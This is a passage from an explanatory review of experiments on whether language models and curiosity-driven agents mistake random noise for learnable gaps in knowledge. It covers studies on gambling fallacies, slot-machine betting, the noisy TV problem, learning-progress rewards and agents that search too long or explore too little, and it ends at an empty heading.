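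*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) tested whether a frontier model could predict which gaps it could close by reasoning. The model estimated its chances of settling each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. Its average estimate was 62%, but it settled nine, or 10%. When a conjecture it settled was paired with one it didn't, it had given the settled one the higher estimate 71% of the time. It settled three of the eight conjectures it rated at 80% to 89% and two of the 42 it rated below 60%. The model could partly tell which conjectures it was more likely to settle, but greatly overestimated how many. The experiment doesn't show whether the model would also try to close irreducible gaps, because a conjecture's truth isn't a matter of chance.

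## Testing whether language models see patterns in random data

The most direct way to test whether a model mistakes randomness for a gap in its knowledge is to give it random data and see whether it reports a pattern. Psychologists have long run similar tests on people. The *gambler's fallacy* is the belief that an outcome is due because it hasn't come up for a while. When Murray Jarvik (1951) had students guess a random series of two symbols, they became less likely to guess a symbol after it had come up several times in a row. The *hot-hand belief* is the belief that a run will continue. Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky (1985) found that basketball fans expected players to score more often just after scoring, although one professional team's records showed no such effect. The *illusion of control* is the belief that skill or choice affects an outcome that depends on chance. Ellen Langer (1975)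 sold people $1 lottery tickets. Those who had picked their own ticket later asked an average of $8.67 to sell it, while those assigned one asked $1.96.

Whether such a belief is an error depends on what the person knows. After nine heads in ten tosses of an untested coin, expecting more heads is correct. A fair test therefore needs a right answer worked out in advance. Several of the tests on language models used answers that were themselves doubtful.

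### Finding rules in random numbers

In *The Idola Tribus of AI*, Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) gave five models the first five terms of each of 724 number series and asked them to describe the regularity in one sentence. A hundred of the series were random whole numbers from 1 to 99, such as 54, 1, 78, 7, 49. For these, an answer counted as right if it called the series random or gave a rule that fitted. All five models explained every arithmetic series correctly. On the random series, the three best models, which reason before answering, were OpenAI's o3, right 52% of the time, o4-mini (43%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (31%). GPT-4.1 was right 8% of the time and Llama 3.3 never was.

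The wording of the question may explain part of this, because a request to "explain the regularity" implies that there is one.

Some rule also always fits, since a polynomial of degree four or less passes through any five points. But the polynomial has five coefficients, so stating it takes as many numbers as it fits. Five random numbers from 1 to 99 contain about 33 bits, and a rule is a real pattern only if it takes fewer bits to state. The models' errors were cruder, because many of their rules didn't fit the numbers at all.

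### Choosing between groups with equal records

*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with people on three tasks. The study recruited 100 people for each task and sampled each model 100 times.

In the community task, the participant reads 39 statements about two groups of animals and picks a teammate from one of them. The larger group has 18 good acts and 8 bad ones, and the smaller has 9 good and 4 bad, so 69% of each group's acts are good. The investment task has the same form, with 16 good and 8 bad reports about one company and 8 good and 4 bad about another. Mai and colleagues take 50% as the neutral rate of choosing the smaller group or the company with fewer reports, and count a significantly lower rate as an illusory pattern.

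The third task has two stories. In one, a coworker and the boss exchange a burst of emails the day before the boss refuses the participant a promotion. In the other, the families of three rival builders stay at the same guest house, and later all three firms raise their prices sharply. The participant rates how likely the events are to be connected, from 1 to 7, where 4 means "uncertain".

| | Chose the smaller group | Chose the smaller company | Average rating of the connection |
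|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46% | 40% | 4.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4% | 6% | 4.44 |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 21% | 5.89 |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 9% | 5.54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 43% | 6.24 |
| Llama 8B | 17% | 48% | 5.94 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 28% | 37% | 4.14 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11% | 66% | 5.12 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 32% | 30% | 4.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17% | 23% | 6.46 |

The 50% baseline is wrong for a participant who starts out unsure how well the animals behave. If every rate of good behaviour is equally likely beforehand, the expected rate after k good acts out of n is (k + 1)/(n + 2), as for the untested coin. That gives 19/28, or 67.9%, for the larger group and 10/15, or 66.7%, for the smaller. The estimate starts at 50%, and the larger record moves it closer to 69%, the observed rate in both groups. For the companies, the figures are 65.4% and 64.3%. The advantage is tiny, but a participant who has to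 choose should take the option with the larger record every time. By this standard, GPT-3.5 did better than the people. Only a participant who expected more than 69% of acts to be good before reading anything should prefer the smaller group.

A control experiment on four of the models partly avoids this objection. Mai and colleagues gave the larger group the worse record, with 16 good acts and 8 bad, while the smaller group had 9 good and 4 bad. Under a uniform prior, the expected share of good acts is now higher for the smaller group (66.7% against 65.4%), yet the models chose it only 22% to 35% of the time. In the matching test with companies, three models chose the smaller company 35% to 41% of the time, and Llama chose it 57% of the time. The models can compare proportions, since they usually preferred the side with the higher share of good reports when both records were equally long.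 But they seem to give too much weight to the number of good reports.

Even this depends on the prior. The uniform prior has the same weight as two observed acts. If the prior were still centred on 50% but had the weight of six acts, the larger group would again be the better choice. For the companies, the prior would need the weight of more than eight reports to have the same effect. A participant with such a cautious prior isn't obviously unreasonable.

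A rating of 4 isn't clearly right for the stories either, because a meeting of rivals followed by a joint price rise is a classic sign of collusion. Comparing each model's ratings with and without proof avoids this problem. When Mai and colleagues added records proving the connection, GPT-5.2's average rating rose only from 6.24 to 6.98, so it had treated a suggestive coincidence as almost equal to proof. It did respond to evidence, since its rating fell to 2.55 when the supposed cause came after the effect. Qwen2.5 was more cautious without proof, and its rating rose from 4.58 to 6.70 when proof was added.

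### Betting on a losing slot machine

The choices in these tasks have no consequences for the model. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, had six models bet on a simulated slot machine that paid three times the stake with a probability of 30%. A bet therefore changed the balance on average by

0.3 × 3 − 1 = −0.10

of the stake, and the best choice was to stop at once. Each model played 3,200 games, starting each with $100 and playing until it stopped or went bankrupt. In half the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model chose its stake, from $5 to $100. The prompts combined up to five additions, which stated the win rate, stated the payout, hinted at a hidden pattern, told the model to maximise its reward or told it to set itself a target.

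| Model | Bankrupt with fixed bets | Bankrupt with chosen bets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% |

Part of the gap comes from bet size, because a single $100 bet can end a game, while $10 bets need at least ten losses. Lee and colleagues therefore ran a further test in which both conditions had the same maximum bet and the fixed bet was always that maximum. Averaged over three models, letting the models choose their bets still raised the bankruptcy rate by 7 to 45 percentage points, depending on the maximum.

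They then varied how freely Llama could choose its stake. It went bankrupt in 2% of games with a fixed stake of $70, in 5% when it chose a stake once and had to keep it, and in 85% when it could choose again every round. In the last case its average bet was only $31, but it went bankrupt more often because it played about 16 rounds instead of one.

Anyone who keeps playing a losing game will probably go broke, whatever they believe about chance, so bankruptcy alone isn't evidence of a fallacy. How bets change after wins and losses is more informative. The gambler's fallacy predicts larger bets after losses and smaller ones after wins, and the hot-hand belief predicts the reverse. When the models chose their stakes, the share of their balance that they bet rose by an average of 58% after a loss and 28% after a win. Neither fallacy alone predicts increases after both, and because the measure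 counts every decrease as zero, even random changes in bet size would produce them.

Ignorance of the odds explains little of the bankruptcy rate. Among prompts with the same number of additions, those that stated both the payout and the win rate had bankruptcy rates only 5 to 8 percentage points lower. Telling the models that the game loses money on average and that stopping is best had a much larger effect. When the models chose their bets, bankruptcy fell from 32% to 2% for Gemini, from 15% to 0% for Gemma and from 82% to 47% for Llama. Gemini and Gemma may have kept playing because they hadn't worked out that they should stop, not because they believed they could beat the machine.

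### Do the stated reasons cause the bets?

The models often explained their bets in terms that human gamblers use. Claude 3.5 Haiku treated independent outcomes as connected when it wrote that three losses in a row suggested "a potential cold streak". It also showed an illusion of control when it wrote that smaller bets might help because its $5 bets had won and its $10 bets had lost.

Lee and colleagues measured how common such reasons were by searching the models' explanations for set phrases, then compared the results across conditions. When the models could choose their bets, phrases about patterns and streaks became 0.8 to 7.9 percentage points more common in four models and less common in Gemini and Llama. Phrases suggesting that earlier results had changed the odds became more common in some models and less common in others. Telling the models to set a target had a larger effect, making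 phrases from a list based on research into gamblers' beliefs 4 to 45 percentage points more common, mainly those expressing an illusion of control or an inability to stop.

These counts measure wording, and nobody checked them against human readers' judgments. The list for illusion of control includes "my strategy", a phrase a careful player might also use. In one of the study's examples of reasoning about recovering losses, GPT-4.1-mini mentions the temptation to bet more after three losses, then warns that this could use up its money. A search for the word "recover" counts the warning as loss chasing.

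Llama and Gemini had the largest increases in bankruptcy when they could choose their bets, yet they wrote less about patterns. The hint about a hidden pattern also raised bankruptcy less than the instructions to set a target or maximise reward. Both results suggest that much of what the models write about patterns is copied from how people write about gambling and doesn't cause the bets. But the results are averages over many games, so a belief in a streak could still have caused particular bets.

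Lee and colleagues also changed the bets of two of the models by altering their internal activations. They calculated the average difference in activations between rounds with bold bets and rounds with cautious ones. Adding this difference while the model was deciding raised its bets, and removing that component lowered them. This shows that the component affects the size of the bet, but not whether the stated reason also affects it. A direct test would replace the sentence about a cold streak with a neutral one, let the model continue, and see whether it bets a different amount.

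### Are the fallacies fading?

On textbook questions, larger models seem less prone to seeing patterns in random data. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models from 2023 and 2024 a set of classic psychology questions, including one on the gambler's fallacy. Of the ten questions about beliefs, Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash five and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten. Larger models may have learned the published answers, but they also did better at a task that can't be memorised, which was to forecast a series where each value is a fixed share of the previous one plus a random shock. The smaller models overestimated how much carries over, treating some of the noise as a trend, while the larger ones came close to the true share.

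*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newer test battery, measured judgement biases such as anchoring in three models, but its combined score for judgement doesn't show how the models handle random sequences. Warning the models about these biases made their judgements slightly less accurate.

In a cleaner test, *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) showed seven open models 100 tosses of a coin with an unknown bias and recorded the probability they gave to heads on the next toss. Small models stayed too close to 50%. Larger ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%, as if the coin were much more lopsided than the tosses showed. These extreme probabilities may come from the answer format rather than a hot-hand belief, because the prompt told the models to answer with a single letter and the recorded figure was the probability of that letter. A model that gives its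 best guess should nearly always name the more common side, even if it believes that side comes up only 60% of the time.

*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem in its tests of estimates by measuring how far new tosses move a model's stated estimate. Suppose a coin of unknown bias has landed heads in half of its tosses so far, and then lands heads in 12 of 16 new ones. The estimate should rise from 50% to 55% if there were 64 earlier tosses, but to 65% if there were only eight. A larger move therefore means the model is acting as if it had less earlier evidence.

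Nine open models with 8 billion to 397 billion parameters gave 64 coin tosses the weight that 20 to 53 tosses should have when they read the tosses one by one, and the weight of 9 to 151 when they read only the totals. The largest models were no more accurate than the smallest. A model that gives past tosses too little weight treats the coin's bias as less well known than it is, which is a mild form of mistaking randomness for missing knowledge. Three of the models corrected this when they reasoned before answering. They wrote down the counts and then gave the 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67.

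Among newer proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave the tosses close to their full weight in both forms. GPT-6 Sol gave the totals only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the full record.

Li and colleagues also told some models a coin's probability of heads. No number of tosses should change a probability that is known for certain. When asked about the next toss, four of the six models they ran on their own computers still revised the probability after 16 new tosses. The mildest instruction was only to "assume" the probability, so some revision was defensible when the tosses clearly contradicted it.

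These results fit the idea that newer models reason well about chance when a task is plainly statistical and they have room to work through it. This skill doesn't always carry over to tasks presented in other ways. GPT-5.2, for example, rated the stories' coincidences higher than GPT-3.5 did. In Aggarwal's experiment with share prices, too, models that could recognise an unpredictable outcome often didn't check for one unless asked.

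### How to build a sound test

A better test would hide the process that generates the data from the model, but the investigator would know its entropy. A program should generate the tosses, because *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that language models asked for random whole numbers tend to favour 3 and 7. The investigator picks one of several processes for each series and tells the model which processes are possible, so that there is a right answer at every point.

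| Hidden process | Share of heads in the long run | Entropy per toss, once known | Best forecast of heads after a head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 50% | 1 bit | 50% |
| Repeats the last side 80% of the time | 50% | 0.72 bits | 80% |
| Switches sides 80% of the time | 50% | 0.72 bits | 20% |
| Lands heads 80% of the time | 80% | 0.72 bits | 80% |

With this mixture, a model can't pass by calling everything random. Expecting a streak to continue (the hot-hand belief) is correct for the coin that repeats, and expecting it to end (the gambler's fallacy) is correct for the coin that switches. Each is an error only when the coin doesn't behave that way.

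The investigator should have the model give a probability for every toss, score these forecasts by log loss, and compare the result with the best possible score. On a long series from the fair coin, a model that always gives the last side a 70% chance averages 1.13 bits per toss, 0.13 more than the best possible forecast. The direction of the model's errors shows which fallacy it has. Investigators should pool all the tosses that follow a head, not average the share of heads from each of many short series. In series of three fair tosses, the share of heads among tosses that follow a head averages only 5/12, excluding series in which no toss follows a head. Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo (2018) showed that this bias had hidden a real hot hand in some of the original basketball data.

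Testers should ask separately how much more data would help. Suppose the model knows that the coin is equally likely to be fair or the repeating kind, and it has seen 20 tosses. Of the 19 tosses after the first, 13 matched the one before. There is then a 65% chance that the coin is the repeating kind and a 69% chance that the next toss will repeat the last. The uncertainty about the next toss is 0.89 bits, and learning the type of coin would reduce it by 0.07 bits on average. About one fair series in twelve has at least this many repeats, so a model that suspects a pattern here is reasoning correctly even when the coin is fair.

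After 1,000 tosses, the type of coin is practically certain, so a model that still predicts a large improvement on the fair coin is mistaking chance for a gap in its knowledge.

The prompt shouldn't ask for "the regularity". The investigator should present the same series as coin tosses, share prices and wins in a game, since the earlier results suggest that the setting matters. The model should give its numerical forecasts before any explanation in half the trials and after one in the rest. If its forecasts are sound but its explanations still mention lucky streaks, it is describing streaks without using them to forecast.

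## Testing whether agents keep gathering data about noise

An agent that mistakes randomness for missing knowledge is likely to expect more data to help, and so to collect too much. But collecting data is often sensible, so a test for this mistake needs a standard for how much is too much. One such standard, from decision theory, is the value of information, which is the rise in expected payoff from learning something before making a choice.

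### What information is worth

Suppose an agent may accept or decline a bet on one toss of a coin. The bet pays 10 on heads and loses 8 on tails. The coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, with equal chance, and the agent doesn't know which. For this agent the chance of heads is 50%, so accepting is worth

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1.

If the agent could learn the bias first, it would accept with the 90% coin, gaining 8.2 on average, and decline with the 10% coin, which would lose 6.2 on average. That plan is worth half of 8.2, or 4.1. Accepting without knowing the bias is worth 1, so learning the bias is worth 3.1.

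Now suppose the agent knows that the coin is fair. The bet is still worth 1, but a record of past tosses couldn't change the chance of heads or the agent's decision, so the agent should pay nothing for the record.

| What the agent knows | Chance of heads | Best choice | Expected payoff | Value of learning the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 10% coin, no tosses seen | 50% | Accept | 1 | 3.1 |
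| The same coin, after one head | 82% | Accept | 6.76 | 0.62 |
| The same coin, after two heads | 89% | Accept | 8.02 | 0.08 |
| The same coin, after one tail | 18% | Decline | 0 | 0.82 |
| Fair coin, any record | 50% | Accept | 1 | 0 |

The value of additional practice tosses falls quickly, so even an agent with a real gap in its knowledge should soon stop buying them. If a practice toss costs 1, the best plan with the biased coin is to buy one, then accept after heads and decline after tails. This earns 2.38 on average after subtracting the cost of the toss. With the fair coin, the best plan is to accept without buying a toss.

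An agent that mistook the fair coin for the biased one would pay for a toss and then decline a good bet half the time, so on average it would lose 0.5 instead of gaining 1. More tosses might not correct the mistake if the agent considered only those two biases. After five heads in ten tosses, it would again find them equally likely and value the answer at 3.1. The opposite mistake costs about as much, since an agent that mistook the biased coin for a fair one would buy nothing and earn 1 instead of 2.38.

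Ignorance alone doesn't justify collecting data. If the agent lost only 1 on tails, even the 10% coin would be worth a bet, with an average gain of 0.1. The agent would take the bet whatever it learned about the bias, so learning it would be worth nothing. An investigator therefore has to know the payoffs and the price of data, as well as the uncertainty, to call an agent's data-gathering excessive.

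### Rewarding an agent for surprise

Few agents can calculate the value of information, because they would need a list of the ways the world might be and the payoff of every choice in each. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward, and designers often use a simpler substitute. The task itself may pay only rarely, for example at the exit of a maze, so they add a reward that the agent can earn anywhere:

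total reward = task reward + β × curiosity reward,

where β sets the weight of the second part.

In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for its prediction errors. A network called the *world model* predicts what the agent will observe after each action, and the curiosity reward is the size of the error. Errors are large in places the agent hasn't visited, so it goes there, the network learns, and the reward shrinks.

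Agents can learn surprisingly well when prediction error is their only reward. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents this way in 54 environments, mostly Atari video games. One version scored more points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. The agents also learned to stay alive, because losing returned them to the start of the game, which they could already predict.

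Atari games involve little randomness, but where outcomes are random, part of a reward for surprise never fades. Suppose the reward is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the world model gave to what the agent then observed. On average, this equals the entropy of the outcome plus a term for the world model's errors. Learning can remove the errors but not the entropy. A corridor that the agent knows well gives no reward, while a button that switches a television to one of 16 random channels keeps giving 4 bits per press even if the world model is perfect. This is the *noisy TV problem*, the tendency of an agent rewarded for surprise to keep watching a source of pure noise. Burda and colleagues point out that outcomes that aren't random can have the same effect, because the prediction error also persists if the network is too limited, learns badly or lacks an input that it needs.

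To test the idea literally, the researchers used a maze of nine rooms with a reward only in the room farthest from the start. Agents without a curiosity reward never found the goal, and agents with one usually learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television to the maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel, learning became much slower, though some agents did reach the goal consistently after long training.

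*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) explains the failure in terms of the value of information. Watching the television gives the agent no valuable information, but its prediction error is higher there than anywhere else and doesn't fall.

A trapped agent hasn't necessarily mistaken chance for ignorance. Its world model may correctly give all 16 channels equal probability, and the agent will still press the button because it is rewarded for doing so. In that case, the designers made the mistake by treating every error as a sign of something to learn.

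An agent can get stuck gathering data about noise even as its score rises. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) describes an unintended trap of this kind in the Atari game Bank Heist. The player drives a getaway car through mazes, and the banks move to random places whenever the car leaves a maze and comes back. An agent rewarded for prediction error kept driving in and out while dropping dynamite, because it couldn't predict the explosions or the banks' new positions. Banks sometimes appeared on top of the car, so the agent's score rose while it explored less and less of the maze.

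### Paying only for what can be learned

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) lists four causes of prediction error: too little data, randomness, a model that is too limited or lacks information, and training that fails to find the best version of the model. Only the first makes prediction error a useful guide for exploration. Remedies for the noisy TV problem are meant to reward agents only for error from that cause.

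Mavor-Parker and colleagues' approach was to estimate the noise and subtract it. Their world model has a second output, the learned-noise output of Kendall and Gal, which predicts the variance σ² of each pixel in the next image. The reward is the average over all pixels of

(prediction error)² − ησ²,

where η sets how much noise to subtract. With η = 1, a transition that is pure noise pays nothing on average once the network has learned its variance. In a set of small room mazes, one action scrambled about half of what the agent saw next. This hardly affected the agents that subtracted noise, while agents rewarded for plain prediction error visited far fewer places. Noise subtraction also worked in Space Invaders and Super Mario Bros., where the researchers set η to 2. At that setting, fully learned noise pays less than nothing, so the agent has a reason to avoid it.

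As with the river forecasts, σ² can include errors caused by ignorance. If σ² grows to match the whole error, the reward falls to zero and the agent leaves a place where it still had much to learn. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction may not remove exactly the part due to chance, and that the variance estimates become less reliable in unfamiliar places, where the agent needs them most.

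*Random network distillation* instead gives the agent a prediction task with no randomness in it. The agent's network learns to predict the output of a second network, whose parameters are random but fixed, for each image the agent sees. A given image always produces the same output, so the error can fall to zero on any image the agent sees often enough. But static on a screen never repeats, so each image of it is unfamiliar. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that a television with enough different pictures still trapped these agents.

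*Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) uses an ensemble of world models to predict the next observation and rewards the agent according to the variance of their predictions. On pure noise, every model eventually learns to predict the average, so they agree and the reward disappears. But the agent needs several world models instead of one, and until they have seen enough of the noise, they disagree about it as much as about anything else. The agent also gets no reward for exploring where all the models make the same wrong prediction.

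### Rewarding learning progress

Schmidhuber's own answer, also from 1991, was to reward the agent for improvement in its predictions. In the essay *2006* (2007), he restated the principle that the best reward for a curious agent is its predictor's progress, not the predictor's errors. In the simplest version, the world model takes one training step on what the agent has just observed, and the reward is the fall in error on that same observation. Nothing can be learned from noise, so in theory the agent gets no reward for observing it.

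In practice, the simplest version does reward noise. Suppose a predictor gives heads a 50% chance and moves a tenth of the way towards each result. After a head, its prediction rises to 55% and its error on that toss falls from 0.50 to 0.45, an apparent gain of 0.05. If the next toss is a tail, the prediction drops to 49.5%, for a gain of 0.055. The prediction fluctuates around 50% and never improves, but every toss earns a reward because the predictor is scored on the same result it has just moved towards.

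Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, start from a better target, the improvement on everything the agent has observed so far. Calculating this after every step would be slow, but the sum simplifies. An observation made at time t counts in every later step, and the intermediate errors cancel in pairs:

(e_t − e_{t+1}) + (e_{t+1} − e_{t+2}) + … + (e_T − e_{T+1}) = e_t − e_{T+1},

where e_t is the model's error on that observation at time t, and T is the last step. Each visit should therefore pay the present error minus the error that will remain at the end of training. For a model with enough capacity and training, that remainder is the error floor. Nobody knows it in advance, so a second network, the *critic*, learns to predict it from the errors left after each update.

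The experiment uses a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell in one half shows a fixed pattern of 200 black and white pixels, while each cell in the other half shows a new random pattern at every visit. The agent starts on the noisy side of the boundary and makes 35,000 moves. The experiment then measures how well the agent's world model predicts the fixed patterns. A model that had learned nothing and predicted 0.5 for every pixel would have an error of 7.07.

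| What the agent earns a reward for | Final error on the fixed patterns |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Unfamiliar patterns (random network distillation) | 6.84 |
| Cells it has rarely visited | 5.59 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| Nothing; it moves at random | 2.35 |
| Unfamiliar positions (random network distillation) | 2.22 |
| Error above the critic's estimate of the floor | 1.86 |
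| Error above the true floor | 1.74 |

The agent rewarded for prediction error learned essentially nothing about the learnable half. The agent rewarded for one-step progress did much better, but still worse than random movement. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to the variability of an estimate based on a single observation, and the unearned reward in the coin example would also contribute. The critic's estimate for the noisy cells came within 5% of the true floor after 400 moves, long before the world model was accurate, probably because judging how hard a place is to predict is easier than predicting it. The method also partly corrects itself, because if the critic sets a noisy cell's floor too low, the reward stays high and the agent returns, which gives the critic more data there.

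The critic's estimate of the floor includes any error that this network will never remove, whether the error comes from true randomness or from the limits of the world model. Bhaskara and Wang consider this efficient, since the agent then spends its time on what its network can learn. They have tried the method only on this grid.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, tested learning progress in larger environments. Their method also uses a second network, which predicts how large the world model's error was before its latest update. The reward is

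expected log error before the update − log error now.

The expected error matters because a single error varies too much. The paper shows that a reward based on one earlier error can be negative even when the model has learned something. With the expected error, the reward is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing, if the noise follows a bell curve of constant width and some other conditions hold.

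In a three-room maze with 2,176 possible positions, their agent visited 1,348 on average across three conditions, 7.6% more than the next best method. It came a close second without noise, and came first when one wall showed random pixels and when an idle action replaced the view with a random photograph. In a second test, the agent drove a car back and forth in a valley, and one of its controls could replace the true readings with random numbers. The table gives the share of possible states that each method reached.

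| Curiosity reward | Without noise | With noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 77% | 67% | 12% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91% | 61% | 33% |
| Random network distillation | 46% | 28% | 39% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33% | 13% | 60% |
| Prediction error on features the agent can affect | 91% | 13% | 86% |

Learning progress clearly lost the least. Its lead over the ensemble under noise is less certain, because there were only five runs and its results varied by about 15 percentage points. Without noise, the ensemble explored more.

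Rewarding learning progress can also fail in a way these tests don't measure, because some patterns show no sign of progress for a long time. The networks trained only on large pseudorandom number generators barely improved in 75,000 steps, even though the numbers were predictable. An agent rewarded for progress would have left them early, as if they were noise. It would also study anything learnable, even if the knowledge could never change a decision, so even a perfect measure of progress doesn't capture the value of information.

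### Language-model agents that keep searching

A language-model agent usually has no curiosity reward. It decides in words whether to search again, so researchers can ask it to judge the results and compare its answer with what it does next. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents questions that require combining two facts from Wikipedia. The agents had a small collection of paragraphs to search and a limit of eight actions. In some runs the search tool was broken throughout and returned paragraphs belonging to other questions. In others it recovered after one to three failures, broke only at the third result, or worked throughout. An agent therefore could not succeed across all the runs by always giving up early or by never giving up.

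After each result, the researchers asked a copy of the agent whether the result was useful, then discarded the copy so that the question couldn't influence the run. Agents called the results of a broken tool useless 97% to 100% of the time, and all but one of the models recognised a relevant paragraph as useful at least 77% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped to answer on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and chose to answer only one. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it was right on 114, mostly by recalling what it had learned in training.

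Counting how often agents stop doesn't show why they stop. An agent that always answers at step six and an agent that answers after enough bad results can look identical when the tool is broken from the start, because the number of bad results grows with the number of steps. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare runs at the same step. Their contrast is

Δ = P(answer | every result so far judged useless) − P(answer | latest result judged useless, an earlier one judged useful).

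Δ is zero for an agent that stops based on elapsed time and positive for one that stops because bad results have accumulated. They also tested a rule under which, after five useless results in a row, the software around the agent removes every action except answering.

| Model | Δ unaided | Δ with the rule | Right answers unaided | Right answers with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.11 | +0.33 | 19% | 24% |
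| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.02 | +0.37 | 26% | 33% |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.06 | +0.33 | 45% | 47% |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.07 | +0.33 | 51% | 57% |

The rule makes Δ positive by design, so the informative columns are the unaided Δ and the success rates. A negative Δ may be partly reasonable, since an agent that found something useful earlier has more reason to answer. In a separate analysis that allowed for this, each further useless result still made the three smallest models slightly less likely to stop.

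The rule raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success from 50% to 60%. Some of the improvement comes from just making agents answer at some point. A version of the rule that acted on equally frequent random signals did only 1 to 3 percentage points worse. A program that counted the words shared by the question and the result worked about as well as the agents' own judgments.

Instructions were much less effective than the rule. When the prompt stated the limit of eight actions, the smaller models mostly waited until the eighth to stop, and doubling the limit made them wait until the sixteenth. Writing the stopping rule into the prompt worked only partly, and only for two of the four open models. Showing the three smallest models a running count of useless results didn't prompt them to stop. A reasoning mode made Qwen3-32B stop early, but indiscriminately. When the tool would have recovered after two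 failures, the model answered before seeing any real result on 47% of questions.

The unaided agents' continued searching could be reasonable when searches were free and the prompt didn't mention a limit, since a free search is worth making if it has any chance of helping. But the smaller models still waited for the deadline in a further test that deducted 0.05 for each search and awarded 1 for a right answer. Some also acted against their own estimates. At 595 points, Llama-3.1-8B rated answering at once as more likely to succeed than continuing, yet it answered at only 32 of them. Qwen3-8B, by contrast, overestimated the benefit of further searching, so its persistence may partly reflect a mistaken belief.

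The agents' uncertainty was epistemic, because the missing fact exists and is easy to find in a working source. These results therefore don't show that the agents misjudge chance. The agents correctly judged that the broken search tool wouldn't reduce their uncertainty, but they didn't act on that judgment. The same failure could keep an agent searching for next week's lottery numbers after it has said that nobody can know them, but the experiment doesn't test that. In Aggarwal's test with share prices, judging the question first did change what models did next, so the failure may depend on the task.

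### Agents that explore too little

Other experiments suggest the opposite. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang et al., 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on finding the best protein, catalyst or reaction conditions. Each model chose a few candidates, received their measured results, and chose again, usually for ten rounds. For comparison, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts the value of every untested candidate and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction.

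A stated intention to explore appeared in 92% of the language models' reasoning traces. But the models chose candidates close to those they had already tested and avoided the uncertain ones. They covered less of the possible range than *directed evolution*, a simple method that changes one component of the best candidate so far. The strength of the stated intention had no measurable relation to how new a model's choices were.

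The results came from tables of earlier measurements, so a single test would remove any uncertainty about a candidate's value. The agents neglected this removable uncertainty, which is the opposite of gathering data about noise. Akke and colleagues attribute this to the list of past results in the prompt, which the agents seemed unable to think beyond. Telling them to explore made no difference. Giving them the statistical model as a tool helped partly, and when the researchers also removed the list, the agents chose uncertain candidates about as often as a standard exploring algorithm. Better exploration didn't reliably lead to better results, though, since some of the problems reward staying close to a good candidate.

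The models also overreacted to new results. A rational forecaster's next revision should not, on average, raise or lower its confidence in the option it currently favours, because it would already have made any change it could predict. In these models, strong beliefs tended to weaken at the next step and weak ones to strengthen, which is a sign that the earlier estimates had moved too far.

Reading too much into a few results can itself cut exploration short. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, asked an agent to pass arithmetic questions to one of two peers, one right 60% of the time and the other 50%. In most of the 30 runs of 50 rounds, GPT-4, GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-7B each settled on one peer within the first few rounds and kept to it, sometimes to the worse one. The comparison was the *upper confidence bound* rule, which in its standard form chooses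 the option with the highest

success rate so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the round and n is how often the agent has tried that option. At round 50, the second term is about 2.0 for a peer tried twice and 0.4 for one tried 48 times, so the rule keeps returning to options it knows little about. It usually came to favour the better peer.

With peers this similar, early results are mostly chance. An agent that tried both until one succeeded where the other failed, and then committed, would choose the worse peer 40% of the time. Even after 25 trials of each, the better peer would be ahead only about three times in four. The choice also matters little, because an agent that used the worse peer for all 50 rounds would get only five fewer answers right on average. The early commitment that Choi and colleagues observed is a real fault, but better exploration would have improved results little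 in this test.

Searching too long and exploring too little may have a common cause. In both kinds of experiment, agents tended to repeat the kind of action already in their context. After several searches they searched again, and after testing similar candidates they chose another similar one. Neither behaviour tracks the value of information. The common cause is a conjecture, since no study has put the same agents through both kinds of test, and neither kind has been run on the strongest models released later in 2026.

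### Training agents to stop in time

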